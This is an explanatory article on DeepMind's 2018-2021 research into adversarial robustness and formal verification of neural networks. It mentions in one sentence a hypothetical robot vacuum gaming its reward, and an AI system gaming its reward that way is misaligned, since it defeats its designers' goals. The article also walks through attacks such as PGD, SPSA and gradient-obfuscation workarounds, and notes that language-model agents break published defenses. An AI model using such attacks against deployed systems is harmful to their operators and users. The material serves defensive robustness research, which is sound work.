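# DeepMind's Robust and Verified AI Research Program, 2018 to 2021

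## What was the program, and what did it set out to guarantee?

DeepMind's work on robust and verified AI was a research program on making neural networks meet stated requirements, with most of the work published between 2018 and 2021. DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google owns. A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from adjustable numbers, often millions of them, which a training procedure tunes on examples. A network can do very well on average and still fail badly on particular inputs. The researchers wanted to find those failures before deployment, train networks that had fewer of them and, where they could, prove that none existed within a stated range of inputs.

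Pushmeet Kohli, who led the group, set out its aims in a blog post of March 28, 2019, written with Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato and Sven Gowal. The post is now titled *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* on DeepMind's site (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019). Its original title was *Towards Robust and Verified AI: Specification Testing, Robust Training, and Formal Verification*, and Wiblin and Harris (2019) list it under that name alongside their long podcast interview with Kohli, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*.

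### Bugs in learned programs

Kohli and colleagues took their framing from software engineering, where a bug is any behavior that departs from the specification of what a system ought to do. Engineers have spent decades developing tools for catching bugs, from unit tests, which run a small piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers, to formal verification, which proves a property of the code for all inputs. Machine learning had a less thorough routine, which was to train a model on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* that this routine assumes every input comes independently from the same source as the test data. The assumption fails when someone chooses the inputs deliberately. Even when it holds, the routine measures only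 average performance, which is inadequate if a single mistake can have very serious consequences.

The older tools do not carry over easily to large networks, which are made of layers of arithmetic and have no subroutines for a tester to check one at a time. Testers also have less to check a network against. Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that training examples are only a partial specification, because they do not define what the network should do on other inputs. He nevertheless thought ordinary software and learned systems posed the same underlying problem, with a different kind of complexity.

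Networks are trained to recognize sloths because nobody can write a formula that separates pictures of sloths from all other pictures. Without such a formula, nobody can prove that a sloth classifier is right. The group could, however, precisely state certain relations between inputs and outputs, and its guarantees concern these relations. For example, the label should not change when the picture changes very slightly, and a learned model of a pendulum with friction should not predict that the pendulum gains energy. Kohli and colleagues acknowledged that correct behavior is often hard to state, and they listed methods for learning specifications from human feedback as future work.

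The program covered three technical challenges: testing, training and formal verification. Testing meant searching systematically for the inputs on which a system does worst, instead of sampling inputs at random. Training meant changing the learning procedure so that a model would both fit its data and satisfy a list of specifications, since more data alone does not achieve this. Formal verification meant proving that a model's predictions satisfy a specification for every input in a given set. Failures found in testing can be added to the training data, and a bound computed by a verifier can serve as a training target if it takes little enough computation. Interval bound propagation, which pushes a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, is based on this use of bounds. A search can find a case where a specification fails, but only a proof can show that no such case exists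 in the set.

### Scores, margins and small changes

A neural network processes a list of numbers in layers. Each layer computes several weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a simple function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values as input. Its last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes, so a positive margin means the answer is correct.

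A toy network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two classes, cat and dog, is enough to show all this. Let its hidden layer have two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, 2a − b)  and  h₂ = max(0, b − a)

Let the cat score be h₁ and the dog score h₂ + 0.4. For a cat picture with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the first unit outputs 0.8. The second unit's input is −0.2, so it outputs zero. The cat score is therefore 0.8 and the dog score is 0.4, a margin of 0.4 in favor of cat.

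An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the phenomenon in 2013. The 2019 post gives an example in which a classifier labels one photograph a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence and a second a race car with equal confidence, though no pixel differs between the two by more than 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image.

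A claim of robustness therefore has to specify which changes it covers. The set of all permitted versions of an input is called its perturbation set. Most of the group's work used the set in which each pixel's value may rise or fall by at most a fixed amount, epsilon (ε), independently of the others. This set is easy to define but doesn't closely resemble what rain or a dirty lens does to a photograph. Researchers chose it because, for small ε, the correct label stays the same, so any change in the model's answer is an error and nobody needs to relabel the images.

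In the toy network with ε = 0.1, the worst permitted change lowers *a* to 0.5 and raises *b* to 0.5. The margin shrinks to 0.1 but stays positive, so the network is robust at this input. With ε = 0.2, the worst point is *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.6. The second unit switches on at that point, dog scores 0.6 against 0.2, and the margin is −0.4.

### The worst case, from above and from below

Write m(x) for the margin at input x, and S(x) for the perturbation set around it. The worst-case margin is

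M(x) = the smallest value of m(x′) over all x′ in S(x)

and the classifier is robust at x exactly when M(x) is greater than zero. Ordinary testing looks at m(x) alone.

Robustness is one of many possible specifications. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defines the general form as a set of inputs and a function F of the network's input and output, where F ≤ 0 must hold for every input in the set. For robustness, F is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class, with one such condition for each wrong class. Another choice of F can require that a prediction never fall when an input rises, an example Dvijotham and colleagues used.

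In the toy network the worst point was easy to spot, because lowering *a* and raising *b* never help the cat score against the dog score. In a real network it is harder to find, because changing one pixel raises some units and lowers others, and the effects mix in every later layer. There are also too many possibilities to try them all. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number may change by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255, a common setting in this research, a single image can have about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm can do it for every network without the running time becoming unmanageable as networks grow.

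What remains is to trap M(x) between two numbers that a computer can find. An attack is a search for a bad input, and it ends with some particular x′ in the set. The margin there cannot be lower than the lowest margin in the set, so it is an upper bound on M(x); call it U. A verifier works from the other side. It replaces the exact problem with an easier one, a relaxation, built so that its answer can err only in the safe direction, and it returns a number L that no permitted input can undercut. Together,

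L ≤ M(x) ≤ U

If U is negative, the attack has produced an adversarial example and the matter is closed. If L is positive, the network is robust at x against every attack within the set, including attacks nobody has invented yet. If L is zero or negative while U is positive, the question stays open: the network may be fragile and the attack too weak, or the network may be robust and the relaxation too loose. (Papers on verification often put the same thing upside down, as an upper bound on the largest violation of a specification.)

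In the toy network with ε = 0.1, M is 0.1. An attack that stopped halfway, at a = 0.55 and b = 0.45, would find a margin of 0.25 and make the network look safer than it is. A verifier that returned 0.03 would understate the margin but still prove robustness, while one that returned −0.2 would prove nothing, even though the network is robust. Dvijotham and colleagues called their own method sound but incomplete because its proofs are always correct but it can fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

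Kohli used the example of a room to explain to Wiblin and Harris how a verifier can cover infinitely many inputs. A room contains infinitely many points, but six planes (four walls, a floor and a ceiling) enclose them all. A verifier tracks a similar enclosure through the network instead of tracking each point. The difficulty is keeping the enclosure from growing as it passes through the network.

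Over a whole test set, the two bounds become percentages. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the answer. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. The true robust accuracy lies between them. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) identified a problem with reporting only empirical robust accuracy. The average error on held-out data may be too high or too low by chance, which a larger sample corrects. The error measured under attack can only be too low, and correcting it takes a better attack rather than more test images.

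### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard attack in this research is projected gradient descent. It exploits the fact that a computer can cheaply work out, for every pixel at once, whether a slight increase would make the network's error larger or smaller. The measure of error is the loss, a number that grows as the network puts less confidence in the true class. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, gave the procedure in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had made standard in 2017. Start from a random change δ inside the permitted set. Then repeat, for a fixed number of steps,

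δ ← project [ δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x + δ) ]

The sign keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down, and α is the size of the step. "Project" means that any pixel that has strayed beyond ε goes back to the limit. (The name says descent because the method usually serves to minimize something; here it climbs the loss, and with two classes that is the same as lowering the margin.)

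For the toy network, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the search starts from the unchanged picture for simplicity. The first step leads to (0.55, 0.45) and the second to (0.5, 0.5), which is the true worst point. A third step would overshoot, and the projection would return it to (0.5, 0.5). On a real network, the search may settle at a point that is worse than its neighbors but much less harmful than the worst one in the set, so a failed attack is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

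Adversarial training puts this search inside the learning procedure. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to make the average loss on the training examples small. Madry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the worst loss in its perturbation set:

choose θ to minimize the average of [ the largest loss(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ in S ]

where y is the true label. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so in practice projected gradient descent supplies a bad δ for each example and the network trains on the altered image. As the weights change, the old adversarial examples lose their force and the search must run again. Gowal and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range from one end to the other. Each step needs its own pass forward and back through the network, and so the method costs roughly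 eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

Adversarial training worked well enough to become the usual defense. Gowal and colleagues observed in 2020 that methods with guarantees did not yet match the robustness that adversarial training appeared to deliver under attack. This tension between apparent and provable robustness runs through the program's results.

### Where it stood in DeepMind's safety research

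In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the DeepMind safety team divided the technical problems of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) illustrated the division with a robot vacuum cleaner in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. If the robot is rewarded for collecting dirt and learns to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever, its reward is badly specified. If it breaks a vase because its training never included one, it lacks robustness. Assurance covers whether people can understand the robot and switch it off. DeepMind's earlier *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents that did not cover formal verification, had already separated robustness problems, in which the agent's reward matches what its designers want, from specification problems, in which it does not.

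The program belongs mainly under robustness, though narrowly. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes robustness as staying within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, and a picture with slightly altered pixels is hardly an unfamiliar setting. Proof and systematic testing also partly belong under assurance, since people can use them to learn how a system will behave before relying on it. The word "specification" has two meanings here. In the 2018 division, a specification problem is a mismatch between the goal a system has and the goal its designers meant. In verification, a specification is a formal statement against which to check a network. Verification doesn't test whether that statement captures what the designers meant, so a network can be proven to satisfy the wrong specification.

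DeepMind had a separate technical artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety team, which worked on the problems of much more capable future systems. Kohli called the two "sister teams" and told Wiblin and Harris that they shared techniques, while his own team worked on problems already present in machine learning. He thought the underlying questions were much alike, with one large difference. A small formal language can express what designers want from a system with a narrow job, but it is not clear what language could do this for a system that can do anything.

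### The group and its papers

Kohli joined DeepMind from Microsoft in 2017 and soon set up what a profile in TIME calls the Safe and Reliable AI team. The MATS mentor biography *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)* credits Dvijotham as a co-founder. The team's name varies between sources. The 2019 post uses Robust and Verified Deep Learning group, Kohli refers to the safe and robust AI team in his interview, and the abstract of a talk on verification at Los Alamos National Laboratory uses Robust and Verified AI team. By 2023 Kohli's team was called Responsible and Reliable AI, so the dates 2018 to 2021 cover a series of papers, not the team's whole existence.

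The post names seven members (Kohli, Dvijotham, Uesato, Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang) and about twice as many collaborators from elsewhere in DeepMind. Kohli was also running the laboratory's science program, which included its work on protein structure. In a later talk, *Ensuring safety and consistency in the age of machine learning*, Qin described the team's purpose as making sure that every algorithm DeepMind deploys goes through specification checks. This ambition went beyond what the published experiments could support, since they mostly concern standard image collections and simulated environments. Qin said that nobody had yet found an image classifier that completely withstood small perturbations.

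The main papers, in order of date, were these:

- February 2018: in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato and colleagues broke several published defenses with stronger attacks.
- March 2018: in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham and colleagues turned verification into an optimization problem that yields a valid bound whenever the computation stops.
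- December 2018: Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched for rare catastrophic failures in agents that learn by trial and error.
- February 2019: in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin and colleagues extended proofs to properties such as conservation of energy.
- May 2019: Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, showed that unlabeled images can do much of the work of labeled ones in adversarial training.
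- October 2019: Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues presented *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the paper on interval bound propagation, at a computer vision conference, according to ML Anthology's *Gowal, Sven*. A version had circulated since 2018.
- October 2020: in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust models to find out which ingredients mattered.
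- October 2020: *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) brought tighter proofs to networks trained without regard to how easily anyone could verify them.
- October 2021: Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, enlarged the training set with artificial images.

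## Why could a model pass robustness tests and still be fragile?

By early 2018 researchers had published many image classifiers that kept much of their accuracy under the usual attacks. Uesato and colleagues asked whether these classifiers really had few adversarial examples, or whether the attacks were failing to find them. A results table looks the same in either case, so the paper gave the truth and the measurement separate symbols. Adversarial risk, L(θ), is the quantity that adversarial training tries to make small: the average, over examples, of the largest loss in each perturbation set. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is one minus the true robust accuracy. What papers can report is the loss at whatever point some particular attack *f* finds:

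L̂(θ, f) = the average over examples of [ the loss at f(x) ]

L̂ is a surrogate for L and never exceeds it. Uesato and colleagues called the difference, L − L̂, the model's obscurity to the attack. If L̂ falls after a designer adds a defense, the defense may have lowered L, or it may only have increased the model's obscurity.

The cat-and-dog network from the previous section shows how the gap can widen. With ε = 0.2, the worst permitted change lowers its margin from 0.4 to −0.4. Suppose a designer adds a step that rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.1. Rounding doesn't change the worst point, *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6, so the adversarial risk stays the same. But a tiny change to either input now has no effect on the scores, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent that starts from the original picture never moves. It returns a margin of 0.4, which makes the network look robust.

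### SPSA, an attack without gradients

To get around such obstacles, Uesato and colleagues turned an optimization method from 1992 into an attack. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) needs only the network's scores, and estimates the slope from them:

1. Draw a random direction *v* by giving every pixel a +1 or a −1.
2. Compute the margin twice, at x + δv and at x − δv, where δ is a small distance.
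3. Divide the difference by 2δ and multiply the result by *v*. This gives a rough slope for every pixel at once.
4. Do the same for many random directions and average the estimates, so that their errors largely cancel.
5. Move the image a step in the direction that lowers the margin, project it back into the permitted set, and start again.

On the rounded toy network with δ = 0.1, the direction (+1, +1) gives margins of 0.5 and 0.3, so the slope is 1 and the estimate is (1, 1). The direction (+1, −1) gives margins of 0.7 and 0.1, so the slope is 3 and the estimate is (3, −3). The average of the two estimates is (2, −1), which was the network's slope before rounding was added. A step of 0.1 times that slope leads to *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5, where the dog score is 0.2 higher than the cat score. SPSA succeeds because it measures change over a distance large enough to cross the rounding steps, and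 with δ = 0.01 it would have been stuck too.

The attack requires a lot of computation. The main experiments used 8,192 directions per step and up to 100 steps, although many attacks finished in fewer than ten. The number of directions can change the result substantially. In one trial, the same undefended classifier had 29% accuracy when the attack used 256 directions per step and 0% when it used 8,192.

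### What happened to the published defenses

Uesato and colleagues rebuilt five defenses, repeated the kind of test the defenses' designers had used, and then applied a stronger one. ImageNet, which appears in the table, is a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes.

| Defense | Images and ε | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Stronger attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
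| JPEG compression before classification | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which shifts an image toward more typical pixel patterns | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| A denoising network in front of the classifier | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | Projected gradient descent through both networks | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Gradients averaged over the random choices | 1% |
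| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

The denoiser had won a 2017 competition in which the attackers did not know what defense they faced. Its designers had also run what they called a white-box test, in which the attacker knows everything, but they made the adversarial images for the bare classifier and then passed them through the denoiser. An image made to fool one system may not fool another. The denoiser and the classifier together form a single differentiable network, and ordinary projected gradient descent on the pair broke it.

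The results were different for adversarial training, where SPSA did slightly worse than the ordinary attack, projected gradient descent. SPSA succeeded and projected gradient descent failed on only 0.2% of the images. Uesato and colleagues considered this far from conclusive, but it suggested that projected gradient descent was already close to the best available attack on such networks. They had expected this result. They argued that one can ask, before measuring anything, whether an evaluation would find adversarial inputs if there were any, and adversarial training was the only defense in the table they had not suspected.

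### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reached much the same conclusion at the same time. They examined nine defenses due to appear at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which deny an attacker a usable slope but don't remove the adversarial examples. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Uesato and colleagues also tested some of these defenses, and the two groups got nearly the same results for PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 (9% and 10%).

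SPSA treats the defense as a black box, while Athalye and colleagues studied how each defense was distorting the gradient and corrected for it. For operations with no useful slope, such as rounding, they ran the network normally to get its scores but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. In the toy network, this means ignoring the rounding when computing the slope, which gives (2, −1) in a single pass. For randomized defenses, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The resizing defense's designers had dismissed an attack over more of its random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero. For defenses that run a long optimization on each image, during which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up, they searched over a different set of variables.

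Obfuscation can also damage training. One defense encoded each pixel value as a row of binary values and added adversarial training, with a claimed accuracy of 80% under attack. When the attack was modified to work around the encoding, accuracy fell to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The network had trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

Athalye and colleagues listed signs that should make a tester suspicious, such as random guessing that finds adversarial examples a gradient attack misses, or an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change. A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) extended this advice into a guide for testing defenses, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They observed that most papers proposing defenses were quickly shown to be wrong.

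### One wrong class at a time

An attack can also fail on a smooth network, because the wrong class that sets the margin may change from point to point. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with one input and three classes. Moving the input to the right brings one wrong class close to the true class but never ahead of it, while moving it to the left puts the other wrong class ahead. A search that starts on the right climbs to the right-hand limit and stops there without finding the misclassification. With two random starts, the search succeeds 75% of the time.

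The group's remedy, MultiTargeted, assigns each restart a single wrong class and tries to raise that class's score above the true one's. In the example, two restarts always suffice. The paper also proves that one restart per wrong class always finds the worst input if the network is linear throughout the perturbation set and the set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). Under these conditions, the difference between any two class scores has the same slope everywhere in the set, so no search can get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the overall one. The worst input found across the restarts is therefore the worst in the set.

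Adversarially trained networks are nearly linear near their training images. On a CIFAR-10 network that Madry's laboratory had published as a public challenge, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 44.03%, compared with 44.51% for the best earlier attack. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, accuracy fell from 53.44% to 53.07%. These are small gains on networks that many people had already attacked. The attack changed a conclusion on ImageNet, where a network with special denoising layers had looked stronger than a plain one under ordinary projected gradient descent. Under MultiTargeted, the two were level. On Madry's network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, well-tuned ordinary attacks did slightly better than MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attributed this to the network being far from linear, which made more random starts more helpful than a better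 choice of target.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

All of these attacks needed an expert to tune them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that runs with fixed settings. It counts the network as failing on an image if any of the attacks succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that start with very large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these uses a new loss, the margin divided by a difference between scores. The division cancels out any constant that multiplies all the scores. With the usual loss, a designer can multiply the scores by a large constant, which doesn't change the network's answers but can reduce the gradient to zero. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth is a random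 search that uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The exception was a 2019 DeepMind network, whose designers had used 180 restarts and reported 52.81%, while AutoAttack measured 52.84%. DeepMind's network trained with unlabeled images scored only 0.27 points below its reported accuracy, so the group's testing had evidently been more reliable than most.

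Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, then built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. They excluded networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimization loop, since no standard attack handles these reliably. They also invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defense, and added an automatic warning when the random search beats the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points. DeepMind also tested its entries with a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, which typically lowered accuracy under attack by another few hundredths of a point.

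This is still the normal procedure. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized robustness benchmark. Because the full test takes a lot of computation, some researchers shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, used a quarter of the test images, 40 steps instead of 100 and three of the four attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) blamed unreliable results on unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets, and introduced a benchmark that ranks attack implementations.

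Some networks still score well under AutoAttack and then lose accuracy under other attacks. On the RobustBench leaderboard of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network scores 73.71%. A 2024 entry added an operation called MeanSparse to that network and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, apparently a new record. An attack that used a smooth substitute for the operation, a technique Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, reduced the score to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. Another entry added a new component to a DeepMind network that scores 66.56%. The modified network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial images made for the original DeepMind network reduced its score to 64.20%.

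### Are failed attacks enough?

Kohli and colleagues concluded that guarantees require proofs, since no amount of testing can provide them. This is logically correct, but someone could accept it and still argue that strong adaptive attacks give good enough evidence to act on.

For adversarially trained networks, considerable evidence supports the reply. The reported accuracy of Madry's CIFAR-10 network under attack fell from 47% to 44% by 2020, and the 2026 leaderboard still lists 44.04%. A few networks also have a proven minimum accuracy under attack, which can be compared directly with attack results. Croce and Hein's attack reduced an MNIST network's accuracy to 93.96%, at most 0.64 percentage points above the true figure, because the proven minimum was 93.32%. A CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a proven minimum of 32.24% and a measured accuracy of 32.64% under attack. Croce and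 colleagues add that for networks trained without verification in mind, proofs often greatly understate robustness, and attacks give a much closer estimate.

But the close agreement comes from networks trained to be verifiable. Where no tight proof exists, nobody can measure what the attacks have missed. New kinds of defense often fail even when their designers try hard. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defenses, although their designers had all attempted adaptive attacks, and concluded that such attacks cannot be automated. That conclusion looks weaker now. In early 2025, the best language-model agent tested in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) broke 21% of real published defenses on its own. A year later, the agents in *Claudini* (2026) were inventing attacks on language models that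 beat more than 30 existing methods. If expert-level attacks became easy to run, a failed attack would be better evidence of robustness than it was in 2018, but some scores that people trust today would fall.

The reply works for ranking adversarially trained networks and estimating their accuracy to within a point or so, but not for the group's intended use, where a single mistake can do serious harm. An uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points is one image in 250, and when a test's attacks have failed on those images, a user still can't tell from the result which of them are safe.

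## How does interval bound propagation train a network that can be verified?

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), published a year later as *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019), opens with an example of an attack that missed a network's error. The attack, projected gradient descent, could change each pixel of a handwritten eight from the MNIST test set by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It ran from ten random starts, for 200 steps each, and the network still classified the image as an eight. An exact solver, which in the worst case tries every possibility, then found a permitted version that the same network classified as a two. The paper's supplement explains that the misclassified inputs lay in a corner of the permitted set, and that over much of the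 set the gradient did not point toward them.

Adversarial training relies on the same kind of search, so it can miss the same failures. Verified training instead raises a verifier's lower bound on the worst-case margin.

The obstacle to training with bounds is the computation required, since the weights change at every step and each change requires new bounds. Wong and Kolter (2017) had already trained networks this way in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. They computed a convex shape that contains every final-layer output the permitted inputs can produce. Such methods can make training hundreds of times slower. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses a cruder enclosure, a box, and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

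### Pushing a box through the layers

IBP keeps a lower and an upper limit for every unit. For a pixel, these are its value minus ε and its value plus ε. It is convenient to write the limits as a center *c* and a radius *r*, so that the unit lies between c − r and c + r. A layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b then gives

new center = W c + b

new radius = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. The signs go because the largest possible sum has every input with a positive weight at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight at its lower limit. Each input therefore widens the result by its own radius times the size of its weight, whatever the sign.

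A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so applying the ReLU to the lower and upper input limits gives the lower and upper output limits. The same holds for any other function that never decreases. The computer alternates between the two rules until it has limits for the scores.

For the cat-and-dog network with ε = 0.1, interval bound propagation finds the true worst-case margin, 0.1. The first unit has center 0.8 and radius 0.3, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The second has center −0.2 and radius 0.2, so it lies between −0.4 and 0 before its ReLU, which turns both limits into zero. The margin is the first unit minus the second minus 0.4, so its lower bound is 0.5 − 0 − 0.4 = 0.1.

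Here is a network on which the method does badly. It has inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, again with ε = 0.1, and

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

margin = h₂ − h₁ − 0.1

The first unit has center 0.3 and radius 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The second has center 0.7 and the same radius, so h₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. These bounds allow a margin as low as 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1, so IBP cannot prove that the margin is always positive.

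Yet the network is robust. Both units stay switched on across the whole permitted set, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.1, or 2x₂ − 0.1. Its minimum is 0.1, at x₂ = 0.1. The interval calculation failed to show this because it treated the two units as independent, although they share their inputs. h₁ reaches 0.5 only if x₁ = 0.6, and h₂ falls to 0.5 only if x₁ = 0.4, so no single input can produce both values.

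More generally, as long as the ReLUs stay on, two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ act like one layer with weights W₂W₁. The true radius of the output is |W₂W₁| r, but IBP computes |W₂| |W₁| r. In the example, the true radius is 0.2 and IBP computes 0.4, because x₁ cancels in W₂W₁ but taking absolute values first removes the minus signs needed for it to cancel.

The excess width compounds in a deep network. Suppose each unit has 100 inputs of size about 1, with weights of 0.1 and −0.1 in random order. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum is again about 1. The interval widths add up whatever the signs of the weights, so each such layer multiplies them by ten. After four layers the intervals are up to 10,000 times as wide, though the ReLUs may cut off part of that. Interval bounds are therefore useless for an ordinary network, and it is surprising that anyone could train with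 them.

### The training recipe

Gowal and colleagues use the limits on the scores to construct worst-case scores, taking the lower limit for the true class and the upper limit for every other class. Often no permitted input produces this combination, but none can produce a worse one. They then compute the cross-entropy of the worst-case scores. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, converts scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. It rises whenever a wrong class's score increases relative to the true class's, so its value at the worst-case scores is at least as high as at any permitted input. Reducing this value during training therefore lowers an upper bound on the real worst loss.

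The network also has to classify unaltered pictures, so the full loss is a mixture:

κ × (loss at the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss at the worst-case scores)

In the two-unit network, the ordinary margin of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.55, and the interval bound of −0.1 gives a loss of 0.74. With κ = 0.5, the mixture of the two losses is 0.65. Every step has a usable gradient, so standard training can reduce the mixture as it would an ordinary loss.

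One refinement tightens the bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose the true class's score in the two-unit network is h₁ + h₂ and the wrong class's score is 2h₁ + 0.1, so their difference is the same margin as before. Bounding the scores separately gives at least 0.6 for the true class and at most 1.1 for the wrong one, so the margin is at least −0.5. This bound is loose because it takes h₁ at its lowest in one score and at its highest in the other. Subtracting the formulas before bounding gives h₂ − h₁ − 0.1, which is at least −0.1. The last layer of a classifier consists only of weighted sums, and the specification is a difference between two of them, so a computer can always combine the two before applying the limits.

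Finally, training follows a schedule. It starts with ε at zero, where the worst-case scores equal the ordinary ones, and slowly raises it to the target while κ falls from 1, usually to one half. On MNIST, the group trained normally for 2,000 steps, raised ε over the next 10,000 and continued to step 60,000. On CIFAR-10, raising ε took half of the 100,000 steps. The group often used a larger final ε in training than in testing because this gave networks that generalized better. For example, the MNIST networks tested at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 were all trained at 0.4.

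The group also measured how much each component contributed, on MNIST with ε = 0.4. Without the schedule, no network learned anything, and the best reached 11.35% accuracy on a task with ten classes. With the schedule but neither cross-entropy nor the merged last layer, a small network had a median verified error of 30.1%. (Verified error is the percentage of images without a proof, or 100% minus verified accuracy.) Adding both reduced this to 24.9%. For the largest network, they reduced it only from 18.3% to 16.3%. Network size evidently mattered more than either refinement, and IBP takes so little computation that the group could train large networks.

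### Why a loose bound can still train well

Interval bounds are loose for most networks, but training can adjust the weights to make them tighter. In the two-unit example, lowering both weights on x₁ from 1 to 0.8 leaves the margin at 2x₂ − 0.1 for every permitted input, because x₁ still cancels. But h₁ now lies between 0.02 and 0.38, and h₂ is at least 0.42, so the interval bound rises from −0.1 to −0.06. The loss therefore falls even though the network's answers are unchanged. A third network, with a single unit ReLU(2x₂) and a margin of that unit minus 0.1, also behaves identically on the permitted set, and its interval bound is exactly 0.1. Because weights that depend on cancellation raise the loss, training moves toward networks that avoid it, for which the interval bound is accurate.

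Gowal and colleagues found that the interval bounds of their trained networks were often close to the results of an exact solver. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, interval bounds alone gave a verified error of 8.21%, and the solver gave 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96%. The widest gap was on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, where the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%.

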